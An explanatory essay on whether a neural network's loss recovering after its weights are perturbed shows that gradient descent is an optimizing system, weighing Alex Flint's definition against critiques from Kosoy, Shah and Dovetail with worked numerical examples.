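# Gradient descent's recovery from perturbation: trivial, or real evidence of optimization?

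## Gradient descent, perturbation and the idea of an optimizing system

Gradient descent is the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, which training changes a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A *perturbation* is a change made from outside to the state of a running process, such as adding random noise to the weights halfway through training or setting some of them to zero. The fit gets worse at once, but it usually improves again if training continues as before. People who want an exact account of optimization disagree over how much this recovery tells them. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, made recovery from perturbation part of the definition of an "optimizing system". Critics reply that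 any procedure that keeps reducing a quantity will reach a low value of it, whether or not it is perturbed along the way.

### How training lowers the loss

The measure of fit is the *loss*, a single number computed from the weights and the training data. For a curve fitted to measured points, the loss can be the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points. For a language model, as Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each next piece of the training text. It is low when the model gave high probability to what actually came next.

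The training data stay the same during a run, so one can picture the loss as a landscape where each setting of the weights is a place and the loss is its height. The picture has two or three dimensions, but the real landscape has one for each weight, which for large language models means between a billion and a trillion on Aboulalaâ's figures. Nobody can map such a landscape in full, but a computer can calculate the slope at the current weights.

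Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the task to finding the lowest point of a piece of ground in complete darkness with the help of a ball. Put the ball down at rest, let it roll a little, stop it, and let it roll a little more from where it lies. In symbols, one step of gradient descent is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights and L(θ) is the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the minus sign makes the step go the opposite way. The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old weights. The computer then calculates a new gradient and takes another step.

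A short calculation shows why the loss goes down. To a first approximation,

L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≈ L(θ) − η‖∇L(θ)‖²

where ‖∇L(θ)‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. That sum is positive wherever the ground is not flat, so the step lowers the loss, provided that η is small enough for the terms left out of the approximation, which grow with η², not to matter.

How small the step size η must be depends on how sharply the loss curves. Take a single weight θ and a bowl-shaped loss, L(θ) = ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The slope is λθ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 2, the weight approaches the bottom of the bowl at zero. If ηλ is above 2, each step lands farther up the opposite side than the last, and the loss grows without limit. According to *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026), when real networks are trained by gradient descent that uses all the data at every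 step, training typically runs right at this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability.

Gradient descent stops moving where all the slopes are zero. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), repeated steps typically lead at least to a *local minimum*, a point from which no small move leads lower. It need not be the global minimum, the lowest point in the whole landscape. Specialists in classical numerical optimization consider this a weakness of gradient descent, but *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that people who train models are often content with a local minimum.

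For some problems, returning to the lowest loss means returning to the same weights. Hanada shows that in linear regression, which fits a formula that is linear in its weights, a mild condition on the data makes the loss bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Descent with a suitable step size then converges to that point from any starting weights and after any push. A neural network's loss has no such simple shape, and practical training generally produces only approximate local minima, according to *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*. After a push, a run may return to an equally low loss at quite different weights.

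Most training also uses an estimate of the gradient. For a large language model, computing the exact gradient would require a pass through the entire corpus before every step. *Stochastic gradient descent* instead uses the gradient of the loss on a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch. This estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate is off by some amount, so even a very small step may raise the loss on the full data. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, makes this point about the version that uses one example at a time.

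Mini-batch noise can help the weights escape a bad local minimum. Hanada imagines a classifier whose training pictures include several huskies photographed against snow. A local minimum may form around the misleading rule that snow means dog. That minimum is absent from the loss on any mini-batch without those pictures, so the weights can then leave it. A stochastic run can thus move from one local minimum to another without outside interference.

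### A program that recovers

Flint's opening example is far smaller than a neural network: a program of a few lines that computes the square root of 2. The program stores one number, its current estimate x, and lowers the quantity (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. The slope of that quantity is 4x(x² − 2). Flint starts the estimate at 1.0 and sets the step size to 0.001, so that the program repeats

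x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

until the slope, ignoring its sign, falls below 10⁻⁸. At x = 1 the slope is −4, and the first step moves the estimate to 1.004. Near the root, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error, and the program stops after roughly 1,300 steps with an estimate of 1.41421356.

Flint then supposes that he opens the running program with a debugger and overwrites the current estimate. If the new value is 3, the program next computes the slope there, 84, and moves the estimate to 2.916. Later passes continue toward the answer from above, whereas the first run approached it from below. The perturbation changes every later step and may change how many steps the program needs, but the program still arrives at the square root of 2. Flint writes that if both runs have time to converge as far as the machine's precision allows, their outputs will be identical to the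 last bit.

Flint calls this an unusual breed of program compared with ordinary software. If someone overwrites an arbitrary variable in a web server while it handles a request, the server will likely crash or return a wrong answer, unless it doesn't use that variable. The square-root program tolerates interference, but only with one variable. Flint says it recovers from every number the computer can represent, which is too strong. For example, a negative estimate leads to the negative root.

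### Flint's definition and his test cases

Flint builds his definition on this example and on a second one, in which a crew builds a house in a sealed chamber. If someone knocks down a few walls overnight, the crew replaces them the next day and the house still gets built. Flint calls both *optimizing systems*. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a set of configurations, the *target set*, from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and it still tends towards the same target set if something perturbs it on the way. A configuration is a complete state of the system. The system includes everything that does the work, so for the square root Flint counts the computer and the program together and does not look for an optimizer inside the system that acts on a separate object.

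Flint's definition emphasizes whether a system would still reach its end state if someone disturbed it. He contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who judges optimization by whether the world ends up in a state that ranks high in some agent's preferences and would have been unlikely to come about by itself. Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to an existing mathematical one, the dynamical system with an *attractor*, a set of states toward which nearby states evolve.

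He also treats optimization as a matter of degree. A system is more robust the more kinds of perturbation it can absorb and the larger they can be. (Another of his measures, whether a tiny change can give the system a different target, comes up later under the name retargetability.)

A ball in a valley passes Flint's test. The basin of attraction is every position in the valley, because the ball rolls to the bottom from any of them, even if someone moves it or knocks it sideways on the way. It withstands changes to its position and velocity but little else. If it were reshaped into a cube, for example, it would stay where it was. Flint therefore calls this a weak degree of optimization. He then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot could lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the system of valley, ball and robot withstands more kinds of interference.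 The system is also fragile in new ways, because a small fault in the robot's code could disable the robot or reverse its goal.

Flint concludes that billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system. If someone reaches in and shifts one of them, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, and Flint finds no set of configurations towards which the table evolves despite the interference. This conclusion depends on how the outcome is described. The balls come to rest even if someone disturbs them, so a person who took "all balls at rest, wherever they lie" as the target set could argue that the table qualifies. Flint evidently has the positions of the balls in mind, and these don't tend towards any small group of arrangements.

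A satellite in orbit fails for a different reason. Its motion is not chaotic, and a small push produces only a small change of course, but nothing brings the satellite back to its old orbit. (Flint is not quite consistent here. Later in the essay he offers a satellite in orbit as an example of a stable loop that lies wholly inside a target set.)

The AI researcher Daniel Filan used a capped bottle as a counterexample to definitions that count anything as an optimizer if it keeps the world in an otherwise unlikely state. His fellow researcher Abram Demski had come up with the example in a conversation with him. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and there are far fewer states with the water inside than states with the water anywhere. Flint excludes the case because the target set and the basin of attraction coincide. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the system never evolves from a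 larger set into a smaller one. Flint remarks that the same failing shows in the fact that a molecule moved outside the bottle would have no tendency to return.

Of these cases, the ball is the closest to training a neural network. A valley may have several hollows. Flint takes the whole set of local minima as the target set, and he says that a perturbation may send such a system to a different member of the set. His other example is a tree, which still grows to its full size after someone cuts off a few branches, though its final shape changes. With all the local minima as the target set, a ball knocked from one hollow into the next has recovered. If the target set were only the hollow the ball was heading for, it would not have recovered.

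Flint's discussion of gradient descent on a computer assumes a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. The target set is the states of the computer in which its memory holds the one global optimum. The loss of a neural network has many low places, so anyone who applies the definition to training has to decide which of them belong to the target set, a choice Flint's example does not require. Much of the dispute depends on that decision.

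No formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, as the research group Dovetail notes in *Defining optimization*, so the dispute is partly about what "optimization" should mean. In *loss recovery*, someone perturbs a network's weights, training continues, and the loss returns to its earlier level, wherever the weights end up. The question is whether this is evidence that training is an optimizing process in a useful sense or follows merely from taking steps downhill. One view is that recovery is trivial, because descent on a fixed loss settles somewhere low from almost any starting point. Another is that recovery is what optimization consists of, however simple the mechanism. A third is that recovery counts as evidence only when training returns to the same solution after a severe disturbance. "The same" may mean that no barrier of higher loss separates the new weights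 from those an undisturbed run would have reached, or that the two networks give the same outputs.

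## The view that recovery is trivial

The argument that recovery is trivial is that it was certain beforehand, so we learn nothing from observing it. If the step size is small enough, every step of gradient descent lowers the loss wherever the gradient is nonzero. Plain gradient descent also keeps no record of earlier weights, so a perturbed run behaves exactly like a new run started from the perturbed weights. Seeing the loss fall again is therefore just seeing ordinary training a second time. This is a good argument, but each part of it holds only under certain conditions, and some of those conditions fail even for Flint's square-root program.

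### The descent inequality

The claim that small steps lower the loss needs an assumption about how abruptly the gradient changes. A loss is called β-smooth if the gradients at any two settings of the weights differ by at most β times the distance between the settings. In effect, β is an upper bound on the curvature. For the one-weight bowl L(θ) = ½λθ², β is λ.

When the weights move from θ to a new setting φ, the loss changes by the slope at θ times the displacement, plus a correction because the slope changes on the way. At a distance s from θ the slope has changed by at most βs. Adding up these changes over a total distance d gives a correction of at most ½βd². Therefore

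L(φ) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(φ − θ) + ½β‖φ − θ‖²

A step of gradient descent has the displacement −η∇L(θ). The middle term then equals −η‖∇L(θ)‖² and the last term equals ½βη²‖∇L(θ)‖². With θ⁺ for the weights after the step, the result is the descent inequality:

L(θ⁺) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L(θ)‖²

The bracket is positive whenever η is below 2/β, so the loss must fall unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2β).

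This inequality holds however the weights reached θ. Suppose a perturbation moves them to a point where the loss is L′, and suppose the loss, like a sum of squares, can never be negative. Then all the later drops in loss add up to at most L′. With η = 1/β, the squared lengths of the later gradients therefore add up to at most 2βL′, so for any ε > 0, at most 2βL′/ε² of the later steps can start where the gradient is longer than ε. The perturbation affects this bound only through L′, so the guarantee is the same after a large perturbation as after an unlucky initialization with the same loss.

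### A disturbed run as a new run

One step of gradient descent turns weights θ into new weights G(θ), and a training run applies G repeatedly. If someone adds a disturbance δ after t steps, the next weights are G(θₜ + δ), then G(G(θₜ + δ)), and so on. A run that starts at θₜ + δ produces the same sequence. In Flint's program, only the estimate carries over from one pass to the next, so overwriting it with 3 has the same effect as starting the program at 3.

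The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised this point against Flint's definition itself, in a review of his essay for the online forum LessWrong's *2020 Review*. The definition requires that a system evolve towards the target set from anywhere in the basin of attraction, and that it keep doing so "despite perturbations". Kosoy considers the second requirement redundant, because the first already covers perturbations that leave the system inside the basin, and the definition makes no claim about those that knock it out. She concludes that Flint has only described an attractor, and that the essay's value must lie mainly in its applications.

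Her logic is sound for a single push, but under repeated pushes a system can stay in its basin and never reach the minimum. Suppose someone adds 0.001 to the square-root program's estimate on every pass. Each push is harmless by itself, but the estimate settles near 1.473, where the push and the correction cancel, instead of at 1.414. The size of this error depends on how fast the program corrects errors, and we can't infer that speed from the fact that it converges from everywhere in the basin. A supporter of Kosoy's objection could answer that steady interference amounts to a change in the rule, so the program now descends a different loss. That is true, but her argument then works only if "perturbation" means a change to the state and not to the rule.

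Readers of Flint's essay produced examples that make the definition look too easy to satisfy. One reader described a program that does nothing except set a variable to 0 over and over. It recovers from any change to that variable in a single step, and its basin of attraction can be made as large as one likes by widening the range of values the variable can hold. Gradient descent on the bowl L(θ) = ½λθ² is the same program when the step size is 1/λ, because each step takes the weight from θ to θ − θ = 0.

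Another reader asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer. If someone heats one end, the heat spreads until the temperature is the same everywhere. The target set is the states of uniform temperature, and the basin of attraction is every distribution of heat that does not vaporize the bar. The reader pointed out that by one measure the bar even does better than an AI system, because it still conducts heat after losing a tiny piece, whereas losing a tiny piece may disable a computer.

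The comparison is mathematically more exact than the reader claimed. If the bar is divided into segments and the "loss" is half the sum of the squared temperature differences between neighbours, one step of gradient descent moves each segment's temperature towards those of its neighbours. This is the standard approximation to heat flow. With three segments at 90, 30 and 30 degrees and a step size of 0.25, one step brings them to 75, 45 and 30 degrees and reduces the loss from 1,800 to 562.5. If the bar loses no heat to its surroundings, all three segments end at 50 degrees.

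Suppose someone holds a flame to one segment long enough to add 30 degrees to it. The loss jumps and then falls back to zero, but all three segments end at 60 degrees, which is not the state the bar was heading for before. If full loss recovery were enough to show that a process is optimizing in some interesting sense, the bar would qualify, and most people would take that as a reason to require more than loss recovery.

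Flint has one way to exclude the bar, his requirement that the target set be small compared with the basin of attraction. *The ground of optimization* uses this requirement to exclude the universe as a whole. The universe drifts towards maximum disorder, but nearly all of its possible arrangements are already close to that state, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. The requirement also excludes an isolated metal bar if one counts arrangements of atoms, because the overwhelming majority of arrangements with a given energy look evenly warm. If one counts lists of segment temperatures instead, the uniform lists are a tiny minority and the bar qualifies. The reader who proposed the bar preferred the second count because people care about large-scale states. There is no equally obvious way to count the states of a network's weights, which are numbers in a computer.

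The LessWrong post *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* offers a related way to tell the cases apart. It treats optimization as a reduction in entropy. A skilled chess player, for example, steers many possible mid-game positions towards the few in which the opponent's king is trapped. The reduction must be local, because the second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total entropy of an isolated system to fall. An isolated bar that evens out its temperature gains entropy, so it fails this test. A computer that brings many different starting weights to a few final settings passes, because it narrows the range of its stored numbers and gives off heat into the room. But the program that sets a variable to zero also passes, so the test excludes the bar without making recovery any more impressive.

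### A result known in advance

The last part of the argument is the general rule that a test result supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false (the likelihood ratio measures this). If gradient descent lowers every loss from every starting point, then seeing it lower a particular loss after a perturbation is no evidence about whether training has some further property, such as a tendency towards one specific solution.

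If the target is chosen after the outcome is known, success is guaranteed. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* lists among its difficult cases the claim that any system was optimizing for exactly what it ended up doing. Dovetail does not regard this claim as a serious threat to a definition, though a good definition has to deal with it. Loss recovery avoids the problem because the experimenter fixes the loss before training starts and knows its value before the push, so a run that did not return to that value would count as a failure. Whether such failures can happen depends on the process, and the square-root program is small enough that we can answer the question by hand.

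### The square-root program by hand

With a step size of 0.001, the program's update simplifies to

x ← x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

so each pass multiplies the estimate by a factor that depends only on its size. These are the results of overwriting the estimate with six different values.

| New value | Estimate one pass later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.916 | ends at √2 |
| −1 | −1.004 | ends at −√2 |
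| 0 | no change | stops at once and returns 0 |
| 20 | −11.84 | ends at −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42 | ends at √2 |
| 25 | −37.3 | grows until the program crashes |

The factor explains all six. It is positive when the estimate is within about 15.87 of zero, so the estimate keeps its sign and moves to the root on its own side. Between 15.87 and about 22.4 the factor is between 0 and −1, so the estimate jumps across zero but lands closer to it than before. From 20 it lands at −11.84, where the factor is positive, and continues to −√2. From 22 it lands at −20.42, which is still too far out, so it jumps back to 13.46 and then descends to √2. Beyond 22.4 the factor is below −1 and each jump is longer than the last. From 25 the estimates run −37.3, then about 170, then about −19,500. After six passes the estimate has 85 digits, and its fourth power, which the program computes next, is too large for the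 computer's number format. Flint describes this kind of crash in ordinary software when someone tampers with a variable.

The slope is zero at zero, so the program stops there. But zero is a local maximum between the two roots, where the quantity the program should be lowering equals 4. From a nearby value such as 0.0001, the program would have converged to √2 after a slow start.

The program thus recovers from only a tiny part of the range that Flint allows. It approaches one of the two roots only from values within about 22.4 of zero, apart from zero itself and the few values that lead exactly to it, whereas standard computer numbers go up to about 10³⁰⁸. A smaller step size η widens the range but never removes the limit, because the estimate must satisfy x² < 2 + 1/(2η). A step size ten times smaller, for example, extends the range to about 70.7. The outputs of successful runs also differ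 slightly. The program stops when the slope falls below 10⁻⁸, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the root on whichever side it was approaching from, so runs from 1 and from 3 disagree in the ninth decimal place. For runs to agree to the last bit, as Flint says they will if they have time to converge fully, the program would need at least a stricter stopping rule.

The descent inequality guarantees a lower loss only from some starting points. The curvature of (x² − 2)² is 12x² − 8, which grows without limit, so no single β works for the whole number line. Within about 12.9 of zero, the curvature stays below 2,000, so the step size of 0.001 is below 2/β, and every pass that starts there lowers the loss unless the slope is already zero. From 20 the inequality gives no guarantee, yet the loss falls from 158,404 to about 19,100. From 25 the loss rises from about 388,000 to about 1,930,000. The condition on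 the step size is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the loss to fall, and when it isn't met, each case has to be calculated.

### Flat ground and low ground

Even when the inequality holds at every step, it implies only that the slopes eventually become very small. This doesn't show that descent ends up somewhere low, as people who call recovery trivial usually claim, because slopes are also zero at the top of a hill and at a *saddle point*, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others.

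The smallest network with a saddle point has two weights in a row. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. If it has to turn the input 1 into the output 1, its loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

which is zero whenever the product of the weights is 1. The slope for a is (ab − 1)b and the slope for b is (ab − 1)a. If someone sets both weights to zero, both slopes vanish, and the loss stays at ½ for as long as training continues. More training examples or the noise of mini-batches would not help, because on every example the slope for each weight contains the other weight as a factor.

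If someone sets both weights to one millionth instead, the network does recover. With a step size of 0.1, each weight grows by about 10 per cent per step, passes 0.5 after roughly 140 steps and then approaches 1. For the first 120 steps the loss stays above 0.49, so an experimenter who stopped after 100 steps would report that the network had not recovered.

This network fails to recover only from perturbations that make the sum a + b exactly zero. Each step multiplies the sum by 1 + η(1 − ab). While ab is below 1, this factor is larger than 1, so any nonzero sum grows and carries the weights away from the saddle point. If the sum is zero, the weights slide into the saddle point and stay there. The settings with a zero sum form a line in the plane of weights, and a line has no area, so random noise will practically never put the weights on it, but setting both weights to zero always does.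 Whether this network recovers therefore depends on the kind of perturbation, even with the same loss, step size and time allowed.

A different kind of failure can occur when a perturbed run settles in a local minimum much higher than the one it had reached. Adding a slight tilt to Flint's example gives the loss (x² − 2)² + x, which has one minimum near −1.47 and another near 1.35, where the loss is about 2.8 higher. If a run has settled in the lower minimum and is then pushed to x = 1, gradient descent lowers the loss at each step until the run settles in the higher minimum. Loss recovery fails even though the inequality holds throughout.

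The loss may also have no minimum. Consider a classifier with one weight and one training example, with loss ln(1 + e^(−θ)). The loss approaches zero as the weight grows but never reaches it. With a step size of 1, the weight after many steps is roughly the logarithm of the number of steps. If a perturbation pushes the weight back towards zero, later steps make up the lost progress, so the loss recovers without the weight settling anywhere. This loss is convex, with no hills or saddle points. Flint writes that on a globally convex objective gradient descent will certainly reach the global optimum if it has enough time, but this loss has no global optimum.

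The claim that descent on a fixed loss settles somewhere low from almost any starting point depends on the loss landscape, and no general theorem about small steps proves it for neural networks. It may well be true of most networks that people train. Those who find loss recovery unsurprising have usually seen many networks train successfully from random starting weights, and they reasonably expect another success. That expectation can fail, since some damaged networks can no longer lower their loss at all. Loss recovery is trivial for the square-root program near its root because a few lines of algebra prove it in advance. Nobody can do the same algebra for a network with a billion weights, so the outcome of a perturbation experiment on such a network does give some information about the landscape around the run.

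### Large steps and stored state

Practical training also uses step sizes that do not meet the argument's conditions. Full-data training typically runs at the edge of stability, where the step size equals 2 divided by the curvature in the sharpest direction. With that curvature as β, the bracket in the descent inequality is zero, so the inequality does not guarantee that the loss drops. In the bowl picture, each step multiplies the displacement along the sharpest direction by −1, so a push in that direction flips from side to side without shrinking. The loss may still recover from such a push, but the reason then lies in how the real landscape differs from a bowl.

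Most training programs also store more than the weights. A common addition is *momentum*, which keeps a velocity v and updates it together with the weights:

v ← μv − η∇L(θ), then θ ← θ + v

The momentum coefficient μ, often 0.9, is the fraction of the old velocity kept at each step. Perturbing the weights leaves the velocity unchanged, so the disturbed run differs from a new run started at the disturbed weights, which would have zero velocity. Suppose the loss is L = ½θ², with μ = 0.9 and learning rate η = 0.1, and the velocity is −0.3 when someone moves the weight to the minimum at zero. A new run would stay there. The disturbed run moves to −0.27 on the next step and reaches about −0.70 three steps later before turning back, so the loss rises for four steps.

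Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides each step by the square root of that average. This can make recovery from a large push take far longer than recovery from a small one. Suppose the average keeps 99.9 per cent of its old value at every step, and a push produces one gradient a thousand times the usual size. The average jumps to about a thousand times its usual value, so its square root becomes about 32 times as large and later steps shrink accordingly. The average then takes almost 700 steps to fall by half.

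A defender of the trivial view can fairly reply to both cases that the velocity and the running averages are part of the state. The run then has no memory beyond its state, and a perturbation is again only a new starting point, so recovery still counts as a form of convergence. But the loss is still not guaranteed to fall at each step, because the descent inequality applies to steps along the negative gradient and these methods step in other directions. An experimenter would also have to report the velocity and the averages, since the same push to the weights can have different consequences in two runs whose stored averages differ.

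A learning-rate schedule, which changes the step size over the course of training, adds the step number to the state. Take the bowl L = ½θ² again, with a first step size of 0.5 that shrinks by a tenth after every step. A run that starts at θ = 1 ends within 0.003 of the bottom. If someone puts the weight back to 1 after 30 steps, the remaining steps, however many there are, bring it only to about 0.81, because their sizes add up to little more than 0.2. The same push at the first step would have had almost no lasting effect. If a run fails to recover, an experimenter has to repeat the push at different times or restore the earlier step size afterwards to tell whether the landscape prevents recovery or the schedule leaves too little movement for it.

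## The view that recovery is what optimization consists of

People who call recovery trivial can often prove that it must happen. Someone who accepts Flint's definition can agree with the proof and draw the opposite conclusion, because proving that a system must return to its target set after a push shows that the system fits the definition. Similarly, physicists call a material elastic if it returns to its old shape after being stretched. They can derive rubber's elasticity from the thermal motion of its long molecules, and nobody takes the derivation to mean that the elasticity is unimportant.

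If recovery is part of what "optimization" means, observing it only helps establish where the definition applies, and isn't evidence of some further optimization inside the process. We can derive the square-root program's whole basin of attraction algebraically. For a large network, experimenters have to perturb the weights and see whether training recovers, and each recovery shows that one more state lies in the basin. An undisturbed run also counts as optimization if it would have recovered, just as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks.

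### Why Flint chose this meaning

Flint's main reason is that living things correct themselves all the time, but software rarely does. If Flint moves his sleeping dog a few inches, the dog still finds its water bowl when it wakes up. A friend startled by a noise still finishes the math homework. *The ground of optimization* groups the dog, the tree and the square-root program together because all of them, as Flint wrote to a reader, "get back on track" after a disturbance.

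One reader compared this idea to work from the 1950s, when researchers inspired by Norbert Wiener's cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) tried to define purposeful behaviour as robust convergence to a goal.

Self-correction is less rare in software than Flint suggests, though. A program that reads a thermometer every second corrects an overwritten reading within a second. But it gets the right value from outside, whereas the square-root program has to compute it. Its code doesn't contain the number 1.41421356, only a way to tell which direction is better. That seems a better reason to find the program interesting than the fact that it recovers.

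### Shah's reading of training

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized Flint's essay for his *Alignment Newsletter* in June 2020. Flint assumes a convex loss and describes the physical state of the computer, while Shah describes the system by the parameters θ and takes all the local minima of the loss landscape as the target set. Shah writes that if someone changes θ with a debugger while the program is running, the program will probably still work. He calls this quite impressive, but adds that changing any other variable will probably stop the program from working. Shah considers an optimizing system more powerful the more robust it is to perturbations and the smaller its target set.

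Shah had argued before that a definition of optimization needs to account for how a system would behave outside the circumstances it actually encounters. Flint's definition does this because it depends on what would happen after a perturbation. Shah acknowledges that it therefore relies on counterfactuals, but still considers it significantly better than earlier attempts.

Shah's target set doesn't match loss recovery exactly. On the tilted loss (x² − 2)² + x, a push can send a run from the lower minimum to the higher one. Both minima belong to his target set, so by his definition the system still tends toward the set, but an experimenter who looks only at the loss will report a failure to recover.

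The opposite happens with the one-weight classifier whose loss is ln(1 + e^(−θ)). Its loss recovers after any push, but it has no local minimum, so Shah's target set is empty and the program doesn't qualify. The obvious fix is to let the target set be all weights with a loss below some level. With a level of 0.01, for example, the set contains every weight above about 4.6. This also suits real networks better, since their training generally reaches only approximate local minima. But someone has to choose the level, and if it is high enough, almost any run will succeed.

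### Stronger and weaker optimization

Flint and Shah both treat optimization as a matter of degree. Flint describes a series of systems between the ball alone in its valley and the ball with a robot to carry it over barriers, with no sharp line at which optimization begins.

The robot's extra robustness comes with a vulnerability to tiny changes. Flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it or reverse its goal (the latter is an example of what Flint calls retargetability), whereas very few changes of that size would stop a ball from reaching the bottom of a valley.

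We can see the same trade-off in a training program. The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² stays stuck if someone sets both weights to zero. Suppose a programmer makes the program add a small random number to each weight whenever every slope is below 10⁻⁸ in size and the loss is above 0.1. The program now recovers from this push as well, so by Flint's standard it has become a stronger optimizing system. But if someone changes the loss threshold from 0.1 to −1, the program will keep knocking the weights away from every solution it finds.

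Flint uses *duality* to mean how far we can separate the thing being optimized from whatever optimizes it. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic. It copes with changes to the vase but not to its own memory. Training fits this description well, with the weights as the vase and the code that computes the slopes as the robot. A tree has no such division. If someone cuts it off at the base of the trunk, it can sprout a new trunk, and Flint writes that no man-made system can recover from comparable damage.

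He measures robustness by the number of dimensions along which one can perturb a system, and by how large the perturbations can be. Taken literally, the first measure gives training an enormous score, because a network with a billion weights has a billion dimensions to perturb. But these are all changes of one kind. The research group Dovetail has a more useful description for this case. According to Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization*, a system may optimize only along some of the dimensions of its state space, however strong the optimization is by other measures. Training looks like an example, since it corrects the weights and leaves the rest of the computer alone. (Dovetail's interest in the idea is practical. It speculates that very powerful optimizers could be safe if their domain were limited.)

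### Dovetail's "boring optimization"

Dovetail accepts the main consequence of Flint's definition. The entry "Attractors as boring optimization" in *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts at a definition will count any path that starts in a basin of attraction as optimizing. But most people care about optimization because it is in some sense unusual, surprising or impressive, and a very simple system with an attractor is none of these. Dovetail answers that attractors do represent optimizers, but that agents are the more interesting class. Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, has written all of these pages so far. He explains in *About this wiki* that they state the group's opinion and that its members may hold other views.

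Dovetail's *Optimization* differs from Flint in defining an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. For training, the ordering can rank weights by their loss, with the lowest loss at the top. A run whose loss falls then qualifies without any reference to perturbations. Robustness appears only later on the page, as one measure of strength for systems in which we can attribute the optimization to a specific region, which Dovetail calls the optimizer. So one can accept that simple attractors optimize and still deny that optimization consists of recovery.

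Dovetail also measures optimization in bits, if we can assign probabilities to the states. Suppose that one in 1,024 settings of the weights has a loss as low as the one a run has reached. Reaching that loss counts as 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If a perturbation raises the loss to a level that one setting in four would match, the run loses 8 of the 10 bits. If training restores the old loss in 80 steps, its average *optimization power*, which is optimization per unit of time, is 0.1 bits per step. These numbers depend on the probabilities we assign to the weights, but unlike the label "optimization" alone, they distinguish recovery after a slight push from recovery after severe damage.

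The group's more recent work mostly concerns agents and their inner structure. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, which came out of its fellowship programme in May 2025, is about whether a result from control theory can serve as a "selection theorem", a result that lets us infer something about a system's structure from the behaviour it was selected for. Cifuentes (2026), a Dovetail fellow, extends a theorem of this general type in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The original theorem shows that, within a particular framework, anyone who can query an almost optimal and general agent can approximately reconstruct its environment from the answers. It assumes that the agent never acts at random and can observe its whole environment. Cifuentes removes both assumptions and weakens the requirement of generality.

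A program that lowers one fixed loss is hardly general in this sense, and recovery alone doesn't support a comparable inference, since a ball in a valley recovers without containing a model of the valley. In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, from December 2025, Daniel C (a Dovetail contributor) and Aram Ebtekar still describe optimization as "convergent attractor" behaviour. But they divide the world into an agent, the part that the agent is trying to optimize, and the remaining environment, which Flint's definition doesn't require.

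### Black holes and condensing water

Readers soon found systems that fit Flint's definition but that few people would call optimizers. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who credited the example to Ramana Kumar, asked whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system that optimizes for a really big black hole. Flint answered that it does, and that a large planet close to several smaller ones would qualify too if their mass eventually collapses into the large one. He compared both cases to a ball rolling down a hill and noted that a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to hurdles. For this reason, he said, his definition isn't yet a very good definition of agency. He gave much the same answer about a container designed so that water poured anywhere into it evaporates and condenses in the middle.

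Some writers readily group such things together. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) describes the large-scale structure of the cosmos, the Earth's climate and training by gradient descent all as flows towards attractors. It notes that machine learning differs in that human engineers shape the basins by specifying the architecture, loss function and algorithm.

If galaxies qualify as optimizing systems, then calling training one tells us little about what makes it special. But it does let us describe training without first deciding which part does the optimizing. Altair considers this the insight in Flint's framework, because the alternative is to detect the optimizer, imagine removing it, and measure the difference. Filan had raised a similar problem by asking whether a person's liver optimizes for their income, since they couldn't earn money without it. Flint replies that the person and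 the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there may be no answer to which part is the optimizer. Likewise, we don't need to decide whether the optimizer in a training run is the update rule, the data or the processor.

The label also applies to training, and not necessarily to the network it produces. Flint says that a finished network that identifies faces in images is an AI system but not an optimizing system. Showing that training recovers from perturbation therefore does not show whether the trained network pursues anything.

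Kosoy finds the category too broad for thinking about AI. In her review of *The ground of optimization* she proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, so that an agent can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing which of them it is in. She argues that if we leave out learning and talk only about the risks of optimization, we have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. Plain gradient descent does badly by her standard. It can work on many losses, but the current weights are all it keeps of what it finds about a particular one. Adam keeps slightly more because it also stores running averages of squared gradients.

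The label also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. One reader pointed out that air resistance gradually slows a satellite, so it tends towards ending up as burned wreckage on the ground. Thrusters that hold it in orbit perturb this tendency. But if the target is the orbit, the thrusters are part of the system and the air resistance is the perturbation.

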